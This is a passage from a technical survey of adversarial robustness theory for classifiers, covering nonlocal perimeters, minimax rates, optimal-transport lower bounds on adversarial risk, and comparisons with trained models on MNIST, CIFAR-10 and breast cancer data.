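In that example every true label was positive, and the risk rose by $\varepsilon/2$, half the boundary mass of $\varepsilon$. This factor of one half holds whenever the densities of both classes are continuous. Near any point on the boundary, the classifier is right with probability $\eta$ on the positive side and $1-\eta$ on the negative side. These probabilities add up to 1, so half of the inputs in the strip are correctly classified, wherever the boundary runs. The rise in adversarial risk is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the weighted perimeter, to first order. If the true label jumps at the boundary, as in the striped example, the rise can be as large as the full boundary mass.

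### An exact formula at every radius

The perimeter formula is an approximation for small $\varepsilon$. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, define a perimeter for which it becomes exact. Describe a two-class classifier by the set $A$ of inputs that it labels 1, with label 0 everywhere else, and let

$$P_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\Pr\big[y=0,\;x\notin A,\;\operatorname{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big]+\Pr\big[y=1,\;x\in A,\;\operatorname{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big]\Big),$$

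where $A^c$ is the complement of $A$. Then $R_\varepsilon=R_0+\varepsilon P_\varepsilon(A)$ for every classifier and every distance function. They call $P_\varepsilon$ nonlocal because it looks a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the boundary. The attacker here may move inputs by strictly less than $\varepsilon$, which avoids the measurability problems mentioned at the start.

As an equation, this is the TRADES identity with the boundary error divided by $\varepsilon$. The gain lies in what one can prove about $P_\varepsilon$. It is submodular: the union and the intersection of two sets together have at most as much perimeter as the two sets separately. Submodularity makes the matching total variation convex, and this turns the search for the most robust classifier into a convex problem. Replace the set $A$ by a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1. The worst-case value of $|u(x')-y|$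 then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon}|u(x')-y|\Big]=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon\big(\{u\ge t\}\big)\,dt.$$

The left side is convex in $u$, and the right side is the average adversarial risk over all thresholds. If $u$ minimises the left side, almost every threshold gives a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk.

This is compatible with the result that no convex surrogate is adversarially consistent, even though the hinge loss is exactly twice $|u-y|$ for scores $s$ between −1 and 1, with $u=(1+s)/2$. The inconsistency comes from fixing the threshold. In the ball example, let $u$ be 0.49 at the centre and 0.51 elsewhere. Its worst-case value is 0.51, close to the minimum of 0.5. Thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51 give an adversarial risk of 1, and the other 98% of thresholds give ½. Classifiers normally use a threshold of ½, which lies between 0.49 and 0.51,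 but a random threshold would almost always fall outside that range.

Bungert and colleagues also prove that an optimal classifier exists under mild conditions. In Euclidean space, for every $\varepsilon>0$, at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. Locally, this boundary is the graph of a function whose slope changes between two points by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance between them. The best classifier without an attacker may have a far rougher boundary, so the attacker's presence forces some regularity.

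Convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy to solve. Gradient-based training assumes that each input has a single worst perturbation. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) consider this assumption too strong for most real situations. They rewrite the nonlocal total variation as a maximum over random moves of length at most $\varepsilon$, with a separate set for each class. Image denoising uses a similar formula for ordinary total variation and has fast algorithms for it. Bungert and Schmitt leave an algorithm for adversarial training to future work.

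### Small attack radii

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that the nonlocal perimeter converges to the ordinary weighted one as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, in a sense strong enough to carry over to minimisers. The result assumes that the data lie in a bounded region with a density bounded away from zero. For continuous class densities, the weight is the full density $\rho$, which agrees with the factor of one half above.

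Their theorem also allows discontinuous densities, for which the limit is less obvious. Suppose the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the true label is the sign of $x$, and the classifier's threshold is $t$, with $|t|\le\varepsilon$. The adversarial risk is $\varepsilon$ for every such $t$. All of it comes from the perimeter term when $t=0$, but when $t=\varepsilon$, half is ordinary error and half is perimeter. Shifting the threshold from 0 to $\varepsilon$ therefore halves the perimeter, and the limit takes the smaller value.

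If some inputs have evenly split labels, several classifiers reach the Bayes risk. Bungert and Stinson show that, under a regularity condition, sequences of optimal robust classifiers have limits among these as the attack strength goes to zero, and that the limits have the shortest decision boundaries of the group, measured by weighted perimeter.

Convergence in volume means that the volume on which two classifiers disagree shrinks to zero, which can still leave thin tendrils or tiny islands. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) rules these out on any bounded region, provided that the difference between the two class densities has a nonzero gradient at the boundary of the Bayes classifier. The optimal robust region then converges to the Bayes region as the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, measured in Hausdorff distance, the largest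 distance from a point of either region to the other region. The proof compares the optimal classifier with a copy relabelled on a patch where one label is clearly more likely. For small $\varepsilon$, the gain in accuracy from relabelling outweighs any added perimeter.

The proved rate is $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is about 0.68 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=10$, ignoring constants. Morris and Murray expect the true rate to be $\varepsilon$.

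### More than two classes

The one-input-at-a-time proof of the two-sided inequality extends to $K$ classes. If two different labels occur in the ball, at least one of them is wrong, so the attacker still always succeeds. The lowest possible error at an input can now be as high as $1-1/K$, and the same bookkeeping gives

$$\tfrac1K\big[R_0(f)-R_0^*+B_\varepsilon(f)\big]\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(f)-R_0^*\;\le\;R_0(f)-R_0^*+B_\varepsilon(f).$$

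The upper bound is as good as before. The lower bound weakens as the number of classes grows, but only where the labels are very noisy.

*On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) extends the total variation formula to classifiers that output a probability $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. The rise in risk under attack is $\varepsilon$ times a sum of nonlocal total variations, one per class. For smooth $f_i$ and small $\varepsilon$, each is about $\int\|\nabla f_i\|\rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the density of class $i$. The paper also proves that an optimal classifier of this kind exists.

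With more than two classes, converting a probabilistic classifier back to one with definite labels may increase its adversarial risk, because there is no longer a single threshold to choose. Put three equally likely inputs, each from its own class, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and let $\varepsilon=0.55$. The attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three. A classifier with definite labels can give that point only one label, so it can protect at most one class, and its adversarial risk is at least ⅔. A classifier that splits its prediction evenly between the two classes whose inputs can reach the point is right half the time in the worst case, so its risk is ½. García Trillos and colleagues note that randomising never helps in this way with two classes.

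### Minimax rates

So far the classifier was given, or the data distribution was known. A learner has only $n$ labelled examples, and Zhang, Peng and Yang determine how small it can make the excess risk under attack. They consider two classes and inputs that fill the cube $[0,1]^d$, with a density between two positive constants. Two further assumptions concern $\eta(x)$, the probability of the positive label:

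- Smoothness $\beta$: for $\beta\le1$, moving one coordinate by $t$ changes $\eta$ by at most a constant times $t^\beta$. For larger $\beta$ a similar condition applies to its derivatives. Each coordinate may have its own $\beta$.
- Margin $\alpha$: the probability that $\eta$ is within $t$ of ½ is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer inputs whose label is nearly a coin flip.

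The minimax rate is the expected excess of the best learning method on the distribution that is worst for it. Up to constants, it is

$$n^{-\bar\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\bar\beta+d)}+\psi(\varepsilon),$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the harmonic mean of the smoothness values. The first term is the usual cost of learning from a finite sample. The attack term $\psi$ depends on the smallest smoothness value, $\beta_-$, and has three regimes. The examples use $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$:

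| Condition | $\psi(\varepsilon)$ | Example | Value before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\beta_-<1$ | $\varepsilon^{\beta_-(1+\alpha)/(\beta_-+1)}$ | $\beta_-=1$ | 0.032 |
| $\alpha\beta_-=1$ and $\beta_->1$ | $\varepsilon\log(e/\varepsilon)$ | $\beta_-=2$ | 0.056 |
| all other cases | $\varepsilon$ | $\beta_-=3$ | 0.01 |

For $\beta=1$ the exponent is $1.5/2=0.75$, so the attack adds about three times as much error as it would under a linear rule. The middle row looks worse than the first only because the logarithm is large at this radius. The order reverses below about $\varepsilon=0.0001$, though unknown constants could move that point.

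In the first regime, the assumptions do not uniformly bound the perimeter of the Bayes classifier, so no single $K$ works for all the distributions. In the last regime, the cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as it would be with a bounded perimeter.

Extra smoothness in some directions reduces the learning term but not the attack term. In two dimensions with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, raising the smoothness of one coordinate from 1 to 3 improves the learning term from $n^{-0.375}$ to $n^{-0.45}$. The attack term stays at $\varepsilon^{0.75}$ because the attacker can perturb the input along the other coordinate, where the smoothness is still 1. More data doesn't reduce the attack term, and in the worst case it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

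The dominant term depends on the sample size. For $d=1$, $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the learning term is $n^{-1/2}$ and the boundary term is $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. With 10,000 examples they are equal at $\varepsilon\approx0.002$, and the boundary term is larger for stronger attacks. The theory gives no useful rate for raw images, because the learning term is 0.99 with $d=3{,}072$ and 50,000 examples.

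The method that fits polynomials in small cells attains the rate. Approximating $\eta$ within cells of width $h$ adds about $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ to the error, which favours small cells. In the first regime, however, the boundary mass is about $\varepsilon h^{\alpha\beta-1}$, which grows as the cells shrink because a finer fit can follow more twists of the boundary. The two terms are equal at $h=\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$, which explains the cell width given earlier. In Peng and Yang's work on adversarial regression, there is no label to flip, so a width of order $\varepsilon$ was enough.

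### Erase or retain

To show that no method does better, Zhang, Peng and Yang construct distributions that offer the learner only bad options. On a short interval, let $\eta$ be above ½ on one part and below ½ on another, each of width about $h$ and each by about $h^\beta$. A classifier can treat this wiggle in two ways:

- It can erase the wiggle by predicting one label throughout. It is then wrong on one part, which costs about $h\cdot h^\beta=h^{\beta+1}$ in ordinary risk.
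- It can retain the wiggle by predicting both labels. Then a boundary lies inside the interval, and inputs of total length about $\varepsilon$ are within reach of it.

Each wiggle therefore adds at least about $\min(h^{\beta+1},\varepsilon)$ to the loss. The most damaging choice is $h=\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$, where both options add $\varepsilon$. The margin assumption limits the number of wiggles, because inputs inside them have nearly even label probabilities. Their total length can be at most about $h^{\alpha\beta}$, so there can be at most about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ of them.

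With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the width is 0.1 and there are about 3.2 wiggles. Each adds 0.01, so the total is 0.032, as in the table. In the logarithmic regime, wiggles at many different scales each add about $\varepsilon$, and the number of useful scales grows like $\log(e/\varepsilon)$.

The same choice arises without label noise in the striped example of TRADES. A classifier that follows the stripes is vulnerable at every input, while one that predicts one label everywhere is wrong on half of them.

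### The price in accuracy

Erasing wiggles lowers the boundary mass and raises the ordinary risk, so a learner who must stay accurate can't erase them all. Zhang, Peng and Yang quantify this by capping the ordinary excess risk at a budget $b$, for $\beta_-\le1$ and $\alpha\beta_-<1$. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attack term becomes, before constants:

| Budget $b$ for ordinary excess risk | Attack term |
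|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.1 |
| 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Between the two ends, the attack term is $\varepsilon\, b^{-1/3}$, so increasing the budget $b$ eightfold halves the term. The budget can't be arbitrarily small, because no method can beat the ordinary learning rate.

A learner that insists on the best possible ordinary rate therefore gives up some robustness. In the one-dimensional example, the attack radius shrinks with the sample size as $\varepsilon=n^{-1/2}$. The best achievable excess under attack is of order $n^{-3/8}$, but it rises to order $n^{-1/3}$ if the ordinary excess is held to its best rate, $n^{-1/2}$. The conflict is mild in this example, because the ratio between the two, $n^{1/24}$, grows without bound but, leaving constants aside, reaches 2 only at about 17 million examples.

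### Simulations and breast cancer data

The best cell widths depend on smoothness values that are unknown in practice. Zhang, Peng and Yang's method, ALPHA, therefore sets aside part of the sample and picks the widths with the lowest error under attack on that part. In the experiments, it repeats this over 11 random splits and takes a majority vote. They tested 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08 and averaged the simulations over 100 repetitions.

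The first simulation isolates the effect of choosing widths with an attacker in mind. It uses 400 examples and $\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14(2x-1)|2x-1|$, which flattens where it crosses ½ and so belongs to the logarithmic regime. The boundary mass rose sharply with the attack radius when the researchers chose the widths by ordinary validation error. It stayed much lower when they chose by error under attack, and the ordinary risk rose only modestly.

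A second simulation used 200 to 600 examples and an $\eta$ that was rough in one coordinate and linear in the other. Allowing different widths for the two coordinates clearly lowered the adversarial risk at small radii but made little difference at large radii. This fits the theory, in which unequal smoothness affects only the learning term. A third simulation used 3,000 examples and radii of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. The excess under attack was nearly flat for small budgets, then fell, then flattened again, matching the shape of the budget table.

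They also compared ALPHA with two nearest-neighbour methods and two neural-network training methods, TRADES and PGD-AT (which trains on attacked inputs). On simulated data with two features, ALPHA had the lowest adversarial risk at small and moderate radii and was competitive at larger ones. These data favour ALPHA because they satisfy the smoothness assumptions it relies on.

The breast cancer data provide a test outside the model. They contain 569 cases, 357 benign and 212 malignant. The researchers used three features of the cell nuclei and replaced each value by its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation of 0.08 can thus move one feature past about 8% of the cases. All methods trained for a radius of 0.08. The table gives the test error averaged over the 17 radii and over 100 random splits into training and test data:

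| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% | 0.17 |
| PGD-AT | 6.79% | 0.18 |
| TRADES | 7.01% | 0.19 |
| Nearest neighbours on pruned data (AP-kNN) | 8.92% | 0.22 |
| Robust 1-nearest neighbour | 9.61% | 0.24 |

The lead over PGD-AT is 0.44 percentage points, or about half a case in a test set of 114. The lead over the nearest-neighbour methods is more convincing. The experiment uses only three features, so it also can't show whether controlling the boundary mass this way would work for images, where the number of cells would be far larger.

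### Learning a classifier with a small boundary mass

Statistical rates don't determine how much computation it takes to learn a robust classifier. Even for halfspaces, the classifiers whose boundary is a hyperplane, the fastest known learning method is polynomial regression, which outputs the sign of a polynomial instead of a halfspace. For normal inputs, a halfspace's boundary mass is at most about 0.8 times the radius, but the sign of a polynomial can be much more vulnerable, as the product of 100 coordinates shows.

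Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, repair this. Their input distributions include the standard normal, and the labels may be arbitrary. For an accuracy parameter $\tau$, their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within a constant times $\tau$ of the best halfspace, and whose boundary mass at radius $r$ is at most a constant times $r+\tau$. It works in three steps:

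1. Fit a polynomial to the labels, with constraints on how often a *random* perturbation changes its value. Unlike worst-case constraints, these are convex and easy to check.
2. Turn the polynomial into labels by cutting it at a threshold. A random threshold meets each requirement on average, but perhaps no single one meets them all together. The algorithm therefore combines four thresholds and uses each in a different slab of the input space.
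3. Correct the result locally. If random perturbations of an input usually change its label, flip that label.

The last step, a form of randomised smoothing, removes small islands. The first two steps ensure that it reduces accuracy only slightly.

The correction relies on the property of halfspaces that at most half of the random perturbations of any input cross the hyperplane. Other robust classifiers can lack this property. Lange and colleagues give the example of a band between two parallel hyperplanes $r/100$ apart. Nearly every perturbation of an input in the band leaves it, so the corrector would erase the band, even though its boundary mass is only of order $r$.

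Their 2026 algorithm handles every classifier with boundary profile $K$, for normally distributed inputs. It achieves an error within $\tau$ of the best such classifier and a boundary mass of at most a constant times $Kr$. The obvious approach would penalise the range of the polynomial over each ball, much as TRADES does for a network, but computing that range is NP-hard. Instead, they fit a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with one extra coordinate $a$, which plays the part of a distance, and require

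$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|\;\le\;\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

Under this condition, increasing $a$ by $r$ raises $Q$ by at least as much as any move of length $r$ in $x$ could lower it. Hence $Q(x,-r) \le Q(x',0) \le Q(x,r)$ for every $x'$ within $r$ of $x$, so $Q(\cdot,0)$ varies over this ball by at most the gap $Q(x,r)-Q(x,-r)$. The algorithm keeps this gap small on average. A random threshold between 0 and 1 then separates two points of the ball with probability at most the gap. The full algorithm enforces the condition only on average and smooths the polynomial afterwards.

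The boundary profile also shows which shapes are robust by nature. For standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions, up to constants:

| Region labelled 1 | Boundary profile $K$ |
|---|---|
| Ball | 1 |
| Intersection of $m$ halfspaces | $\sqrt{\log m}$ |
| Box aligned with the axes | $\sqrt{\log d}$ |
| Any logical combination of $m$ halfspaces | $m$ |
| Any convex set | $d^{1/4}$ |

An intersection of 1,000 halfspaces is thus hardly less robust than one of 10, but an arbitrary combination of 1,000 may be.

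Neither algorithm is practical. Apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, the halfspace algorithm takes time $d^{1/\tau^2}$, which is $d^{100}$ for $\tau=0.1$. The general algorithm takes about $d^{K^2/\tau^2}$ when $Kr$ is at most of order $\tau$. Lower bounds for a broad class of learning methods suggest that these running times are close to the best possible for normally distributed inputs with arbitrary labels, even when robustness is not required. Keeping the boundary mass small therefore adds little to the time needed for learning in this setting.

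## Measuring how far the classes overlap

A large boundary mass may come from the choice of classifier, or it may be unavoidable because the classes lie close together. To tell which, we can find the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could achieve on the given data. This optimal adversarial risk, $R^*_\varepsilon$, depends only on the inputs, their labels and the attack. It involves no scores or gradients, so a particular model's smoothness doesn't affect it.

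Two examples from different classes conflict if their attack balls (the sets of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each) share a point. The attacker can move either example to that point, where the classifier must treat both alike. In the Euclidean norm, the balls share a point when the examples are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The earlier inputs 0.01 and −0.01 conflict at radius 0.02, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least ½ on them.

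### A linear program for the optimum

The zero-one loss is convenient here, even though its jumps ruin gradient bounds. Let the classifier output a probability $h_k(x)$ for each label $k$ and draw its label at random. Its chance of an error is then $1-h_y(x)$, which is linear in the probabilities. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, use this to compute $R^*_\varepsilon$ exactly for a finite data set:

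1. For an example $v$ with true label $y$, let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to $y$ anywhere in the attack ball. If example $v$ has weight $p_v$, the accuracy under attack is $\sum_v p_v q_v$.
2. Suppose the balls of several examples, all from different classes, share a point. Each $q_v$ is at most the probability of that example's label at the shared point. Those probabilities sum to at most 1, so the $q_v$ do too.
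3. Conversely, some classifier achieves any non-negative $q_v$ that satisfy these constraints. At each point, give each class the largest $q_v$ among its examples whose balls contain the point. These examples share the point, so the total is at most 1, and any class can have the remainder.

Therefore

$$1-R^*_\varepsilon=\max_{q\ge0}\sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal E,$$

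where $\mathcal E$ contains every single example and every set of examples from different classes whose balls share a point. The examples and these sets form the conflict hypergraph, which is like a graph except that an edge can join more than two points. The original problem ranges over all functions of the input, but this linear program has just one unknown per example.

The dual program describes the attacker. For each set $e$, the attacker picks a shared point and sends probability mass $z_e$ there from each member. The classifier's label probabilities at that point sum to 1, so it classifies at most $z_e$ of this mass correctly. If the attacker moves all the mass in this way, no classifier's accuracy can exceed $\sum_e z_e$. The two programs have the same optimal value, so a classifier and an attack that give equal values must both be optimal.

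### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

Suppose three equally likely examples, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side $s$, and the attack norm is Euclidean. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around any two examples meet when $s\le2\varepsilon$. All three balls share a point only when they reach the triangle's centre, which is $s/\sqrt3$ from each corner, so $s$ must be at most $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon\approx1.73\,\varepsilon$.

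If $s$ lies between $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, the constraints are $q_1+q_2\le1$, $q_1+q_3\le1$ and $q_2+q_3\le1$. Adding them gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le\tfrac32$, so the average accuracy is at most ½. Splitting predictions evenly achieves this bound, as in the earlier triangle with side 1 and $\varepsilon=0.55$. The matching attack flips a coin to choose one of the two sides that meet at each example, then moves the example to that side's midpoint. If the classifier must assign each input a fixed label, each $q_v$ is 0 or 1, so it can protect only one example.

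If $s\le\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$, the attacker can send all three examples to the centre. The constraint becomes $q_1+q_2+q_3\le1$, and randomising no longer helps:

| Side of the triangle | Conflicts | Best loss, randomised labels | Best loss, fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $2\varepsilon$ | None | 0 | 0 |
| Between $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ | Pairs only | ½ | ⅔ |
| At most $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$ | All three | ⅔ | ⅔ |

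An analysis of pairs alone can't distinguish the last two rows, and its error grows with the number of classes. Take ten equally likely examples from ten classes, all at distance $s$ from one another. Any $m$ of them can be perturbed to a shared point once $\varepsilon\ge s\sqrt{(m-1)/2m}$, and the best loss is then at least $1-1/m$. The best loss jumps to ½ at $\varepsilon=0.5s$ and climbs to 0.9 by $\varepsilon=0.67s$, but the pairwise constraints alone still give ½.

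The weights matter too. If the three examples have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always predicting the first class has a loss of 0.4. No classifier does better, whether or not all three balls meet. Conflicts among three examples raise the optimum only if every weight is below ½. (Dai and colleagues print the formulas for this case as losses, but they are accuracies.)

The best loss also depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the balls are boxes aligned with the axes, and if every two boxes overlap, all of them share a common point. Three equally likely examples that conflict in pairs therefore have a best loss of ⅔, and the case in the row with ½ never occurs.

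For Euclidean attacks on images, Dai and colleagues check for shared points using only the distances between examples. If $D$ is the matrix of squared distances, the sphere through all the examples has radius $1/\sqrt{2\,\mathbf 1^\top D^{-1}\mathbf 1}$, which gives $s/\sqrt3$ for an equilateral triangle with side $s$. If the sphere's centre lies outside the shape the examples form, as it does for an obtuse triangle, a smaller sphere through fewer of the examples determines whether there is a shared point.

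Finding the best classifier with fixed labels is harder, because it requires choosing the heaviest set of examples in which no two conflict. This problem is NP-hard in general, but not with two classes. Conflicts then only join a positive example to a negative one, so the linear program has an optimal solution in which every $q_v$ is 0 or 1.

### Two classes as a transport problem

For two equally likely classes, the optimum has a simple form that also covers continuous distributions. Optimal transport studies the cheapest way to match the mass of one distribution with that of another. Let matching a positive input with a negative one cost 0 if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart and 1 otherwise, and let $D_\varepsilon$ be the lowest possible average cost. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that

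$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

In every free match the two inputs conflict, so any classifier is vulnerable on at least one of them. Suppose there are 100 examples of each class, and the best matching contains 30 free pairs. Then $D_\varepsilon=0.7$, and any classifier makes at least 30 errors among the 200 examples, which is 15%. By a classical theorem about matchings, it is possible to choose 30 examples whose removal leaves no conflicts. A classifier can get all the others right, so the lowest achievable error is exactly 15%.

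At $\varepsilon=0$ the formula gives the Bayes risk. Pydi and Jog extended the formula to classes of unequal size. They also showed that $R^*_\varepsilon$ equals the Bayes risk after the attacker has made the two distributions as hard to tell apart as possible.

In the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the lowest achievable error is $\Phi(\varepsilon-0.5)$ for $\varepsilon \le 0.5$. It rises from 31% without an attack to 46% at $\varepsilon=0.4$ and 50% at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

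In higher dimensions the attack can also change which features are worth using. Let each feature have standard deviation 1 and be independent of the others within a class. One strong feature has mean 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, while 100 weak features have means 0.1 and −0.1. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1 can shift every feature by 0.1, which makes the weak features useless. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues for normal classes then gives:

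| Classifier | Risk without attack | Risk at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack (uses all 101 features) | 7.9% | 26% |
| Best under attack (uses only the strong feature) | 16% | 18% |

No classifier achieves both 7.9% and 18%. Some loss of ordinary accuracy is therefore a property of the data, not a failure of training.

### Many classes as a barycentre problem

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, describe the version for $K$ classes. Write $\mu_i$ for the distribution of class $i$, with total mass equal to the probability of the class. The attacker moves each $\mu_i$ to some $\tilde\mu_i$, shifting no input by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\lambda$ be a distribution of mass that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_i$ everywhere. Then

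$$1-R^*_\varepsilon=\min\big\{\text{total mass of }\lambda\;:\;\lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i\text{ for every class }i\big\}.$$

The formula holds because the best classifier predicts whichever class has the most mass at each point after the attack, and the total mass of the smallest $\lambda$ is the sum of these largest masses. The attacker tries to make the classes overlap so that the same mass in $\lambda$ covers several of them. This is a generalised barycentre problem, where a barycentre is a distribution central to several others. When all three examples in the triangle can reach the centre, a mass of ⅓ there is enough. When only pairs conflict, $\lambda$ must have a mass of ⅙ at each of the three midpoints, or ½ in total.

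An equivalent version is a multimarginal transport problem, which matches groups of inputs from different classes instead of pairs. It minimizes the total mass of the groups, subject to two constraints: each group must have a shared point, and the groups together must use up all the mass of every class. On a finite data set, this is the attacker's linear program, with $z_e$ as the group masses.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

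Practitioners usually train with cross-entropy, so García Trillos and García Trillos derive the lowest expected worst-case loss for a broad family of losses. (Bhagoji and others had treated two-class cross-entropy in 2021.) For cross-entropy the constraints on $q_v$ stay the same, and only the objective changes:

$$\min_q\;-\sum_v p_v\log q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal E.$$

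This problem is no longer linear, but it is still convex. A parameter $\alpha$ connects the two losses through

$$\ell_\alpha=\frac{1-q^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

which is the zero-one loss at $\alpha=0$ and approaches cross-entropy as $\alpha\to1$. The loss never decreases as $\alpha$ grows. The zero-one optimum is therefore a valid lower bound for cross-entropy, but a loose one, as the triangle shows:

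| Conflicts | Zero-one optimum | Cross-entropy optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| All three | 0.667 | 1.099 |

The optimal classifiers can also differ. When the three examples have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and all three balls meet, the zero-one optimum gives the first class probability 1 and the other two probability 0, so its cross-entropy is infinite. The cross-entropy optimum assigns each class a probability equal to its weight, for a loss of 0.95. García Trillos and García Trillos show more generally that an optimal classifier may give a class zero probability when $\alpha<1$, but never when $\alpha\ge1$.

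They computed the bounds for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The lower bound rose with both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, so the gain over the zero-one bound also appears on real images. Their solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large $\ell_\infty$ radii, but an intermediate value such as $\alpha=0.75$ can still give a better bound there than the zero-one loss.

These are bounds on the cross-entropy a model can reach under attack. They don't give a better bound on the model's adversarial risk. Cross-entropy is not adversarially consistent, so reaching the optimal cross-entropy doesn't necessarily minimise that risk.

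### Leaving out the large conflicts

The number of possible conflicts grows very fast with the number of classes, and solving general multimarginal problems is NP-hard. Dai et al. and García Trillos et al. therefore truncate the problem by ignoring conflicts among more than $m$ examples, which still gives a valid lower bound.

Dai and colleagues interpret truncation as a hint to the classifier. The attacker must give the classifier a list of $m$ labels that includes the true one. In the triangle with $m=2$, the list always rules out one class, so the loss is ½ even when all three balls meet.

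García Trillos and colleagues bound the loss of precision. If the optimal attack on the full problem sends mass $\lambda_k$ to points shared by exactly $k$ classes, the truncated bound is too low by at most

$$\sum_{k>m}\Big(\frac km-1\Big)\lambda_k.$$

For the triangle with $m=2$ this is $(\tfrac32-1)\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$, exactly the difference between ⅔ and ½. Truncation therefore introduces little error if the best attack rarely uses large groups. The search can also stop early, because a set of examples has a shared point only if all its subsets do. At small radii, few candidates remain.

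On images, conflicts among three or more examples matter little at the radii tested. In the CIFAR-10 training set at a Euclidean radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, and adding them did not change the bound. At radius 4, computing the bound took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with triples. With sets of four, the computation hadn't finished after a day.

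An upper bound on the optimal loss confirms that the truncated lower bounds miss little. Suppose we put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. No two kept examples conflict, so some classifier with fixed labels gets all of them right under attack. An example with $k$ conflicts is kept with probability $1/(k+1)$, and averaging these probabilities over the examples gives a guaranteed accuracy, which bounds the optimal loss from above. Dai and colleagues used a weighted version of this argument to obtain upper bounds close to the truncated lower bounds, up to a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

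Solving a separate two-class problem for each pair of classes and combining the answers is also fast, but it gives a much looser bound. This bound corresponds to an attacker who must choose which two classes to confuse before seeing the image.

### Optimal losses on image data

The computed optima are low. In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) compared the cat and dog classes of CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 5) and found that the optimum was still 0 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 40/255. In Risse and colleagues' ten-class comparison, both networks misclassified more than half of the images at a radius of 4/255.

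Distances between images explain the low values. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the average Euclidean distance from an image to the nearest one of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. A typical deer therefore has no conflict until the radius reaches about 4.1. The average distances are smaller in MNIST, at 4.3 for the digit 1 and 7.1 for the digit 0. The hardest pairs are 4–9 and 7–9 in MNIST and bird–deer in CIFAR-10.

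Dai and colleagues compared the optima with the best certified models on a 2023 leaderboard, again for Euclidean attacks:

| Data set | Radius | Optimal loss | Certified loss of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | about 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | about 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | about 0 | 0.8 |

Part of this gap may come from weak certificates, which can only overstate a model's adversarial risk. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where they trained a network with TRADES on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, then attacked it on the same images. At a radius where the optimal loss is near 0, the network's loss was about 0.6, little better than the 0.67 of guessing. An actual attack caused these errors, so the true loss is at least that high. Failure to generalise can't explain the loss, because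 the network was trained on the same images.

The remaining possible causes are the architecture and the optimisation. Dai and colleagues found that larger networks helped only at radius 1, the smallest they tried. They also removed the images that even the optimal classifier gets wrong and trained on the rest, but at radius 3 this raised the loss on the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64. For two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues had already found that the gap between trained networks and the optimum widens as the radius grows, most of all on CIFAR-10.

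### Why a sample can understate the overlap

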